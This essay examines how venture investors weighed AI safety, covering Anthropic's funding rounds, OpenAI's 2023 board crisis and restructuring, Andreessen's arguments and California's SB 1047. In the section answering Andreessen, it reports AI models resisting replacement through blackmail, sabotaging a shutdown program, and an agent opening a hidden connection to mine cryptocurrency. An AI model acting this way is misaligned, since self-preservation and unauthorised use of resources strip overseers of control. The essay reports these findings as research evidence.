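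The clearest refusal on safety grounds came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about the dangers of AI for many years. Dai turned down an invitation to invest at a valuation of $1 billion because he thought Anthropic took the danger too lightly. He did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough.

Investors who hesitated in later rounds mostly cited price and a lack of information. The closest thing to a complaint about the company's mission appears in Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati's (2026) article in The Information, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. One Silicon Valley investor went ahead with an investment after writing down an unusual risk, that Amodei didn't seem to care about making money.

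Some investors could still have declined because they found the talk of catastrophe silly or off-putting. They would have little reason to admit that now that the company is worth $965 billion, and saying they didn't understand the technology may be less embarrassing. The stories investors do tell also tend to be about regret. In Tremendous' *My $698,000 Miss on Figure and Anthropic* (2026), a small investor who usually put in $5,000 at a time calculates the paper profit lost by passing on the two companies about three years earlier.

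### How Menlo invested without revenue or forecasts

By early 2023 ChatGPT had made language models famous, so investors who declined Anthropic could no longer say they didn't know about the technology. Spark Capital led the Series C in May 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. Anthropic also named Google, Salesforce Ventures and Zoom Ventures among the investors.

Menlo Ventures could have led that round but chose a smaller part. Matt Murphy, the partner responsible, explained the decision on the podcast The Peel in October 2026, and the Chinese business site Huxiu published a detailed write-up, *Anthropic 早期投资人深度访谈* (2026). Murphy's colleagues first considered the potential return. Anthropic had no revenue and a valuation of more than $4 billion. Even if the valuation doubled, the gain would hardly affect the fund, and the usual target of a tenfold return would require a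 valuation of $40 billion or more, which sounded crazy at the time.

Menlo also had no suitable fund for the investment. Anthropic was too expensive for its early-stage fund, and its growth fund was meant for companies with a product and sales. The partners made an exception because they believed Anthropic had one of the best technical teams in the field, its models did well on tests, and it was at least the second-best company in an enormous market. They also wanted to get to know the company so they could lead the next round.

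Menlo Ventures' accounts of this period do not quite agree. *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026) says that Anthropic was "pre-product, pre-revenue" when the firm first invested. But *Our Investment in Anthropic* (2023), published when Menlo announced the deal, says that Anthropic was already helping to power products from Slack, Notion and Quora. Anthropic had launched its Claude model that March. Menlo may have decided to invest before the launch and announced the deal afterwards. Both accounts would then be roughly true, though the 2026 one makes the bet sound bolder. The title of 20VC's *Leading Anthropic's First Ever Round* (2026) is less accurate, since the first round that Menlo led was Anthropic's fourth.

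Murphy says that once Claude was on the market, Anthropic's reported revenue went from nothing in April 2023 to about $85 million by the end of the year, and that Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. By that autumn Menlo wanted to lead the Series D, at a valuation of about $18 billion, but its main fund could contribute only $50 million to $100 million.

Menlo therefore set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate fund that pools money to buy a stake in a single company. It was the first in the firm's fifty-year history. An Anthropic executive had impressed Menlo's limited partners at their annual meeting in November 2023, and several asked whether they could invest alongside the firm. They soon expressed interest in investing $200 million to $300 million. Menlo aimed for more than $500 million, including money from its own fund.

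Anthropic then barred Menlo from sharing financial forecasts with potential investors, allowing it to show them only a few pages of public product information and the previous year's revenue. Several large state pension funds replied that they could not responsibly invest on that basis. Murphy spent 30 to 45 days worrying that Menlo had promised more than it could deliver, and says the firm's survival seemed to be at stake. Three of Menlo's limited partners eventually took part, and the deal closed in early April 2024. Murphy says each has made well over $1 billion on paper, based on the price of Anthropic's latest round.

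The pension funds' refusal was reasonable even though it proved expensive. An ordinary venture fund can survive many failures because one winner may pay for them, but this vehicle would own only Anthropic shares. The limited partners also had to choose the investment themselves, which they normally leave to the venture firm. Gompers and colleagues found in their survey that some venture firms don't make forecasts, but a pension fund has to justify its decisions to the people whose retirement depends on them.

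In the refusals Murphy describes, the pension funds objected to missing information and Menlo's partners had objected to the price. Anthropic's safety mission played no part. Menlo's interest in the company was also commercial. By the Series D, Murphy was most impressed by Anthropic's fast growth, better models and partnerships with Amazon and Google.

### What investors said about safety

Investors often publish a short essay when they announce a deal. These essays are partly advertising to founders and the venture firm's own limited partners, and they leave out doubts that might embarrass the company. They do show which reasons the firm was happy to give publicly.

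Menlo Ventures published three pieces, including *Tripling Down on Anthropic* (2025). Salesforce Ventures' *Behind the Investment* (2026) looks back at the decision to join the Series C three years earlier. After Lightspeed led the Series E, its partner Ravi Mhatre made a broader argument in *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025), presenting Anthropic as proof that safety is good business. Point Nine's *Why We Invested in Anthropic* explains why a firm that specialises in very young companies bought shares at a $380 billion valuation.

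| Investor | Main reasons given | How safety appears |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2023 | The team's record and a huge market | The founders' purpose, and a product quality |
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Technical leadership and rapid adoption by businesses | A product quality |
| Mhatre, Lightspeed, 2025 | Large contracts and fast-growing sales | Mainly a sales advantage, with some concern about wider harm |
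| Salesforce Ventures, 2026 | The founders' research and their focus on business customers | A sales advantage |
| Point Nine, 2026 | Revenue growth and more capable models | Not at all |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | The founders, and room for another independent lab | Not at all |

Menlo's 2023 essay comes closest to treating safety as a moral aim. It calls Anthropic "a focused bet on safety research" and says the founders wanted to start a race to the top, in which labs compete to be safer. But it does not say that Menlo invested for the same reason. Where the essay discusses the product, the problems Menlo expects safety research to solve are invented facts and offensive output.

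Two years later Menlo was writing about models that businesses could trust, and by June 2026 it did not mention safety when explaining its first investment. The 2026 post also had a different purpose, which was to celebrate the firm's fiftieth birthday and announce $3 billion in new capital, split between two funds. The omission therefore may not mean that safety stopped mattering to Menlo once Anthropic was making money.

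Salesforce Ventures gave safety a much larger role that same year. Its investors were sceptical when they first met Amodei, who described Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to judge and revise its own answers using a set of written principles. Salesforce Ventures says that it tried the approach with technology chiefs at large American companies and with Salesforce's product teams, and concluded that it was "a key selling point". It doesn't say what those people were asked or how many liked the idea. Salesforce, its parent company, now uses Claude in its products, so Salesforce Ventures also has a customer's reasons to praise the model.

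Point Nine became an Anthropic investor almost by accident, when Anthropic bought Vercept, a company Point Nine had backed. Point Nine could exchange its Vercept stake for Anthropic shares and buy more. It was impressed that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and it had seen many developers switch to Claude as the models improved.

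Lead investors have given shorter explanations in Anthropic's announcements. In 2023 Spark's Razavi praised a team "dedicated to building safe and capable AI systems". In Anthropic's (2025) Series F announcement, Divesh Makan of ICONIQ spoke of the leaders' values and the future of responsible AI, which sounds more like a moral aim. In February 2026 Choo Yong Cheen of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, said Anthropic's standards of safety, performance and scale would drive its long-term success. Three months later, Anthropic (2026) quoted all four lead investors in the Series H. They talked about customers, technical progress and the company's culture, and none of them mentioned safety. Anthropic chose which quotations to publish, so the change may reflect what it wanted to advertise as much as what its investors cared about.

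None of the six essays says that preventing a catastrophe would be worth a lower return. Where an essay gives safety as a reason to invest, the investor expects it to make the product better or easier to sell.

### The argument that safety sells

Mhatre's essay contains the fullest version of that expectation. It begins with Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that shut its main pipeline in 2021 after criminals locked its computers and demanded a ransom. Mhatre argues that Rubrik, a data backup company in Lightspeed's portfolio, benefited from attacks like this because it had built security into its product from the start, while competitors had to add it later. Rubrik's customers could restore their systems in minutes, and its revenue eventually passed $1 billion a year.

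Mhatre expects AI to follow the same course. A finance chief won't let a model close the accounts if it might invent figures, and a compliance officer needs to explain the model's decisions to a regulator. On this view, safety research speeds up sales, because large companies will sign contracts sooner, and pay more, for a model they can trust. A lab that neglects safety may produce impressive demonstrations but fail customers' tests.

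Some evidence supports this. In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about a model not making things up or behaving unpredictably. Research meant to keep AI under control can also improve a product in unexpected ways. Big Technology partly credits Anthropic's safety work for the appeal of Claude's personality, which helped win over users in 2023.

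Mhatre's own evidence does not establish whether companies chose Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its safety or its ability. The tool reached $500 million in annualised revenue about three months after its full launch, which Mhatre attributes to companies trusting it not to damage their code. They may simply have found it good at programming, which is closer to Point Nine's explanation. Mhatre does not compare Claude Code with an equally capable but less safe tool, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

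Mhatre also says that Anthropic could not have won a US government contract worth up to $200 million without Claude's reliability. But the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts with the same ceiling in 2025, so whatever qualified Anthropic was not unique to it. In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the department, the customer Mhatre had used as an example, over Amodei's refusal to allow "all lawful uses" of its models.

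A larger problem is that the essay uses "safety" to mean two different things. Mhatre warns that researchers have shown loss of control to be more than a theoretical possibility, and says humans must keep ultimate control of AI. But most of the customers' worries in the essay are about corrupted code, false accounts and legal trouble. These problems hurt the company that buys the model, so it will pay to avoid them. A bank that uses a model for bookkeeping would still get accurate accounts if that model could also help a stranger make a biological weapon, so the bank has little reason to pay extra for protection that mostly benefits other people.

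The comparison with Rubrik has the same weakness. Ransomware hurts the company whose computers it locks, so that company will buy protection, but the worst harms from AI could fall mostly on people who are neither customers nor investors. A buyer might still take a lab's precautions against weapons as a sign that it is careful about everything else, and lawsuits after an accident could ruin the lab. Either possibility would give safety some commercial value, but Mhatre offers no evidence of how much.

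Safety measures that guard against catastrophe can differ from those that help sell a product, and Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are an example. According to The Information, researchers worried in 2025 that the Claude 4 models they were developing might be especially good at helping people make such weapons. Anthropic built filters to detect dangerous conversations, but they were expensive to run and often flagged harmless ones. When the finance team complained that the filters were reducing profit margins, Amodei replied that they were necessary. The account comes from one unnamed person and gives no figures. If it is accurate, Anthropic kept the filters for a reason other than sales, even though they made the product less profitable.

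But early in 2026, competition pushed Anthropic to withdraw a promise not to release a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its protections were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense for one company "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan evidently thought that a lab that held back alone would fall behind, which is hard to reconcile with Mhatre's claim that safety and speed reinforce each other.

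## OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 and investors' distrust of safety governance

Anthropic's investors could describe safety as a selling point, but at OpenAI safety governance meant a board that could fire the chief executive without consulting investors. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, then took him back within five days. Some investors concluded that directors chosen to protect humanity could destroy a company's value overnight. Testimony and documents released since then support some of their complaints, but not their usual explanation of why the directors acted.

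### What OpenAI's investors had agreed to

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a form of AI more capable than people, would benefit everyone. Donations could not pay for the computing power the mission seemed to require, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge.

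OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. In Stanford Technology Ventures Program's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a speaker from OpenAI compares the shares to a bond, because the company's obligation to investors would end once it had paid them the agreed amount.

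Later investors got less generous terms. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the cap with each of them, and Altman said in 2021 that it was down to single digits. A cap that low can make a venture fund lose money even when it finds an extraordinary winner. In the earlier example of a fund with 20 companies, one winner returns 60 times its cost and pays for all the failures. A cap of 100 times would not affect that fund, but with a cap of nine times it would get back only 17 units on the 20 it invested.

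Investors also gave up control by signing agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns, even if this cost them their whole stake. When the mission and returns conflicted, only directors with no financial stake could vote. OpenAI had also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety harder to prioritise. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes a warning in the operating agreement that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

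Many experienced investors still bought shares in OpenAI. Khosla Ventures was among the first. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) also lists Thrive Capital, Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Most of these firms had bought in April 2023 through a $300 million tender offer, in which investors buy shares from existing holders such as employees. The offer valued OpenAI at $29 billion. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and owned 49 percent of the operating company, according to Carrier Management (2023). None of these investors had a seat on the board in November 2023.

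Investors showed little sign of minding OpenAI's nonprofit structure. Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* points out that earlier in the month of the crisis, Microsoft's president had argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than Meta. It also quotes Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, as saying, "People get hung up on structure."

### Five days in November

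OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The independent directors were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Three other directors had left earlier in the year, so four votes were enough for a majority.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors fired Altman. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

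The crisis came at a bad time for employees who wanted to sell shares. Thrive was about to lead another tender offer, for $1 billion of stock or more, at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the valuation in April. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall.

Investors had no votes, so they put pressure on people who had some leverage. *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Microsoft, Thrive and Tiger Global worked to reinstate Altman. According to The Information, Sequoia talked to Altman about coming back and encouraged Microsoft's executives to help arrange it.

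Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the directors hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as chief executive instead. Dario Amodei had turned down talks about a possible merger of OpenAI and Anthropic. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab at Microsoft.

Nadella's announcement gave OpenAI's staff another possible employer. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman three days earlier, also signed.

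The venture firms found this threat almost as alarming as the firing, because Microsoft might have hired OpenAI's staff and left the other investors with shares in an empty company. Some reportedly considered writing their stakes down to zero, and several firms looked into suing the board. Paul Weitzel, a law professor quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI investors consider suing board after Altman's ouster*, thought they would have a "weak case".

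Late on Tuesday the directors gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft later got a non-voting observer on the board. The Information reported that the tender offer was soon moving ahead again at the same $86 billion valuation.

The directors had all the legal power they needed, but much of OpenAI's value depended on employees who could quit. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the staff letter might have meant more if the signatories had no financial interest in the company's valuation. The employees could still have been sincere, since the board had hardly explained itself and many of them admired Altman, the chief executive. Still, the investors' greatest influence may have come from their offer, made before the crisis, to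 buy employees' shares at a price that nobody expected to hold if Altman left.

### Khosla's case against the board

Khosla attacked the directors in an opinion article for The Information. He wrote that their "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed enormous benefits from AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He mocked Toner's job title at Georgetown University, saying that such titles give a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate. He argued that the best companies follow their founders' vision and that the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones.

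This is partly a moral argument. If AI will soon provide medical care to people who have none, a board that delays it does harm, and directors who consider only the dangers overlook that harm. But the argument depends on the dangers being small. Khosla thought they were, and dismissed the existential risk from sentient AI as not worthy of conversation, according to Robison (2023). He also described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, so he stood to lose a great deal if the directors prevailed.

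An investor could share Khosla's alarm without having any opinion on extinction risk. Tom Chavez is a co-founder of super{set}, a firm that starts and funds companies. In *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*, Chavez (2023) argued more generally that chaos follows when a board is not aligned with the aims of management and investors. On this view, the trouble with a safety-minded board is that investors cannot predict what it will do.

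The valuation only weakly supports the claim that the board destroyed value. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion both before and after the firing. Khosla himself said afterwards that OpenAI was "the same or better off than it was last Thursday", according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*. Investors could fairly reply that the price recovered only because the directors backed down.

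A board with no interest in AI safety can also fire a popular founder and cause a staff revolt. But venture investors usually have a seat on a startup's board, so they would normally have known about the plan and could have argued against it. OpenAI's investors had no seat, and its directors were free to put the mission first even if investors lost everything.

### Effective altruism after FTX

Khosla could use "effective altruism" as an accusation partly because of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been the movement's most famous donor and said he was getting rich to give the money away. When his exchange, FTX, collapsed a year before the crisis at OpenAI, customers could not get their deposits back, and the movement's reputation "cratered", in the words of Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried two weeks before OpenAI's directors fired Altman.

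Some commentators attributed the two events to the same sort of person. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* groups effective altruists with "safetyists", "decels" (people who want to slow technology down) and "doomers", calls them "panic-oriented", and cites Bankman-Fried as a well-known example. It concedes that the labels don't fit every director.

The comparison between OpenAI's board and Sam Bankman-Fried is weak. Bankman-Fried took customers' money, whereas OpenAI's independent directors owned no shares in the company and gained nothing by firing Altman. FTX was also a failure of oversight. John Ray, who took charge of it in bankruptcy, reported that many of its companies had never held a board meeting. An investor could just as easily have learned from FTX that admired founders need stricter boards. Sequoia had written off its investment in FTX, but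 it was soon working to bring Altman back.

It is unclear how many of the directors belonged to the movement. Semafor says that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had deep ties to it, while Platformer says only that Toner and McCauley had worked in it. If Semafor is right about D'Angelo, the board that investors welcomed after the crisis still included someone with those ties.

### Why the directors fired Altman

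Within two weeks, Toner denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down and said the decision was about their ability to supervise the company. Many people doubted this, partly because she had just co-written a paper suggesting that ChatGPT's release had pushed rival companies to hurry past their own safety checks.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it concluded that the old board's statement had accurately given its reasons for firing Altman. It found that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that they had the authority to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm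 found that the directors had acted hurriedly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

OpenAI had an interest in the investigation's result, and OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that the company did not publish the full report. But the summary's account of the directors' motives agrees with evidence that came out later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk accused Altman and the company of betraying the nonprofit's purpose, and former directors and executives had to answer questions under oath in the case.

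Sutskever gave the most detailed account in a deposition in October 2025. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining executives and setting them against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear.

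At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Toner testified that there was a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

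ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board". The jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide who was telling the truth about Altman. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk plans to appeal.

These witnesses had reasons to defend their own conduct, but what they said fits what the board said on the first day, before anyone knew there would be a trial. Their accounts are hard to reconcile with Khosla's suggestion that fear of extinction drove the decision.

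Safety was still part of the dispute. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. In 2024 Toner said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Directors responsible for keeping a technology safe have to rely on what the chief executive tells them, so they may treat dishonesty as a safety problem even if no particular product worries them.

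Khosla had better grounds for doubting the directors' competence. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had believed Murati's accounts of events involving other executives without checking with them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever also confirmed that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his own answer was "definitely" no. Toner's position was harsh and likely to frighten investors, but they had accepted it in writing when they agreed that the mission came before their money.

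Aprill and colleagues defend the directors. They argue that the board's legal duty was to the charity's purposes, so it was right to act if it could not tell whether Altman was serving them. They think the crisis showed that Altman had become more powerful than the people meant to supervise him. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* more angrily called the outcome a conspiracy of very rich people to defang a nonprofit. These critics thought the board had too little power, whereas investors had thought it had too much. Both had a point, because the directors were able to fire Altman but could not prevent his return.

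### The end of the profit caps

After the crisis, investors made some of their new funding conditional on a restructuring, which gave them more leverage than they had in November 2023. OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked it. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* asked whether the company might now owe investors $26.6 billion.

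OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The operating business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft 27 percent, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that all these shareholders now own ordinary shares and that the profit caps are gone.

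Under the old rules, an investor who put in $10 million at the April 2023 valuation of $29 billion, with returns capped at nine times the investment, could never receive more than $90 million. By spring 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, so without a cap the stake would be worth about $290 million, before allowing for new shares issued in between. The foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps in return for about a quarter of the company. This is better for the public than the old arrangement if OpenAI does moderately well, but worse if it becomes as valuable as its founders once predicted.

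According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman said at the trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. OpenAI had raised at least $13 billion with caps on investors' profits, so the caps did not deter every investor. But it later needed far more money, from investors who could insist on better terms.

The foundation kept considerable formal power. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of OpenAI's original plan, reports that the foundation can stop the release of a model on safety grounds and that it alone appoints the company's directors, although others can also remove them. Transformer reports that the foundation's directors all sit on the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and may not join the company's board under an agreement with California's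 attorney general. Most of the people who would have to overrule the company for the sake of the mission therefore also help to run it.

### What investors have asked for since

Investors' behaviour since 2023 suggests that they care more about returns and predictable directors than about removing every safety provision. At OpenAI they got ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The company also filled its board with people experienced in running large organisations, including former senior executives of Sony and the Gates Foundation.

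Investors did not get rid of nonprofit control at OpenAI but invested anyway, at valuations roughly ten times the one they had feared losing. They have also invested heavily in Anthropic, where a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors. They do not necessarily like such arrangements. State officials had insisted on the foundation's role at OpenAI, and a fund that rejected it would have had to pass up one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

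In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen trace OpenAI's boardroom conflict to its combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit company. If they are right, replacing the directors would not have been enough, because the next board could face the same conflict. Under OpenAI's new structure, the nonprofit foundation gains when the share price rises, as other shareholders do. That makes a sudden clash with investors less likely, but it also gives the foundation a financial reason not to stop a profitable model.

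## Andreessen Horowitz: from essays against AI fears to campaign money

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), went much further than Vinod Khosla in arguing against AI fears. In June 2023, five months before Khosla attacked OpenAI's directors for firing Sam Altman, Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words, on the firm's website. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023). Less than three years later, he and his co-founder Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million to a campaign against strict AI laws.

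### The claim that AI has no goals

Andreessen's essay discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take people's jobs, increase inequality or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. He argues that AI won't kill everyone because, unlike animals, which evolved to fight for survival, it is code that people build, own and control. He writes that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

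People who worry about losing control of AI don't usually think it has to be alive for that to happen. A chess program has no desires, but it reliably picks moves that lead to checkmate. They assume only that a system is good at bringing about some result, and that training doesn't make that result exactly what the developers intended. Such a system might resist a shutdown because it couldn't finish its task afterwards.

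Some investors made this objection at the time. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, on the blog of the venture firm Point Nine, joked that the sentence about goals could win a prize for packing in questionable assumptions. *Why AI may not save the world*, by a private equity investor who thinks AI might let people live almost indefinitely, called Andreessen's understanding of the risks "quite basic".

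The evidence is better now than it was in 2023. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models managed a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and said it had not seen this behaviour in real use. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow a shutdown, but the model sabotaged the shutdown program anyway in 7 of 100 runs.

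Around the start of 2026, a research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba described an incident it had not staged. During training, an AI agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The agent had not been instructed to do either, and the team found out from firewall alarms.

The evidence undermines Andreessen's step from "not alive" to "controlled by people". It doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, and a sceptic could fairly say that the blackmailing model was acting out a story its testers had written. Andreessen's essay also calls the fear unscientific and asks what hypothesis anyone could test, and the evidence partly answers that challenge. One testable prediction, already borne out, is that capable agents will sometimes get round their developers' restrictions when these hinder a task.

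Andreessen has since made a different argument. In a podcast that the firm republished as *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he says utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, given how messy a world of 8 billion people is. That could be true whether or not AI has goals, but it is a reason to expect more time to prepare and doesn't show that preparation is unnecessary.

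### Moral panic and the motives of the worried

The essay's second premise is that fear of AI is a moral panic. Andreessen points out that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all caused one. He concedes that many technologies had bad effects and that a panic may begin with a legitimate concern, but says panic makes serious problems harder to deal with.

The historical pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Andreessen relies on Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past alarms about technology, and the alarms most worth collecting are those that now look silly. A list of warnings about asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer would suggest that such alarms are justified. To estimate how often they are right, a researcher would need a sample that included both correct and mistaken warnings.

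Much of the essay is about motives. Andreessen borrows an economists' distinction between "Baptists", who sincerely want a reform, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it. The names come from the two groups that gained from America's ban on alcohol. He expects the bootleggers to win by getting rules that protect established companies. Other investors later accused Anthropic of seeking such rules. He also says that "AI risk" has become a cult and compares it with religious movements that expect the end of the world.

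Andreessen also suggests that AI developers who voice fears about their own work exaggerate the danger to claim credit for something important, and he advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words". This is a reasonable way to judge whether people are sincere, but not whether they are right, and Andreessen himself writes in the essay that people's arguments deserve an answer whatever their motives.

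### Lives lost to delay, and the race with China

Andreessen calls the development of AI a moral obligation. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which followed in October, Andreessen (2023) went much further, writing that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He also openly endorses accelerationism and claims that existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle are among the ideas behind a decades-long campaign to demoralise society.

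The word "murder" goes too far, because the same reasoning would also condemn an investor who funded a video game instead of a vaccine. But the underlying point, which Khosla later made about OpenAI's board, is serious. Advocates of delay should take into account the people who would die waiting for a cure.

Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that delaying it by a year would mean a million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kall all 8 billion people, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the threshold is 1 in 800. Someone who thinks the danger is real and that a year of safety work would reduce it could easily believe the reduction would exceed either threshold. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or that other developers would carry on regardless, would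 expect the extra deaths with no gain in safety. The moral argument therefore depends on Andreessen's first premise and on whether delay would make anyone safer. Holding back the most powerful general models also need not delay narrower medical tools.

The last premise is that China's government wants to use AI to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad. Andreessen considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk, and wants the United States and its allies to develop AI as fast as they can. This is probably the strongest part of the essay, because even if the other dangers are real, a country that slows down alone may lose its influence over how everyone else uses the technology.

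However, a race helps only if the winner can control what it builds. If loss of control is a real possibility, speed makes it more likely for both countries, and an American model that escaped its developers' control would be no safer than a Chinese one. Some precautions also protect a country's lead, such as making it harder for foreign spies to steal a model. Andreessen's own plan would let open-source AI spread freely, and anyone could download it, including China.

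The essay proposes to deal with misuse by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. Andreessen notes that creating a biological weapon is already a crime. The law deters people who fear prison, but it offers little protection from someone willing to die, and defenders may need months to vaccinate a population against a pathogen that an attacker released in a day. Andreessen would punish the criminal after the attack, but by 2024 lawmakers in California wanted the developer to take precautions beforehand.

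### What SB 1047 required and what its opponents said

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final version applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, which few if any models had then done. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect their models against theft, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. California's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

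Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, as did Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young startups. In July 2024 Wiener wrote to both firms and accused them of spreading inaccurate claims.

| Opponents' claim | What the bill provided |
|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Early versions made it perjury to lie to the state in a safety certificate. No version made failure to foresee misuse a crime. |
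| The bill would burden startups | It covered startups only above the $100 million threshold, or if they spent over $10 million adapting a covered model. |
| Nobody could shut down an open model after releasing it | The amended duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. |
| Developers would stop releasing open models | Developers kept some responsibility for versions that other people had modified. |

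The claim about jail, which Y Combinator made in a letter for startup founders to sign, was misleading. Perjury means lying knowingly, so a founder who honestly misjudged a risk would not have committed it. Wiener removed the perjury provision in August anyway.

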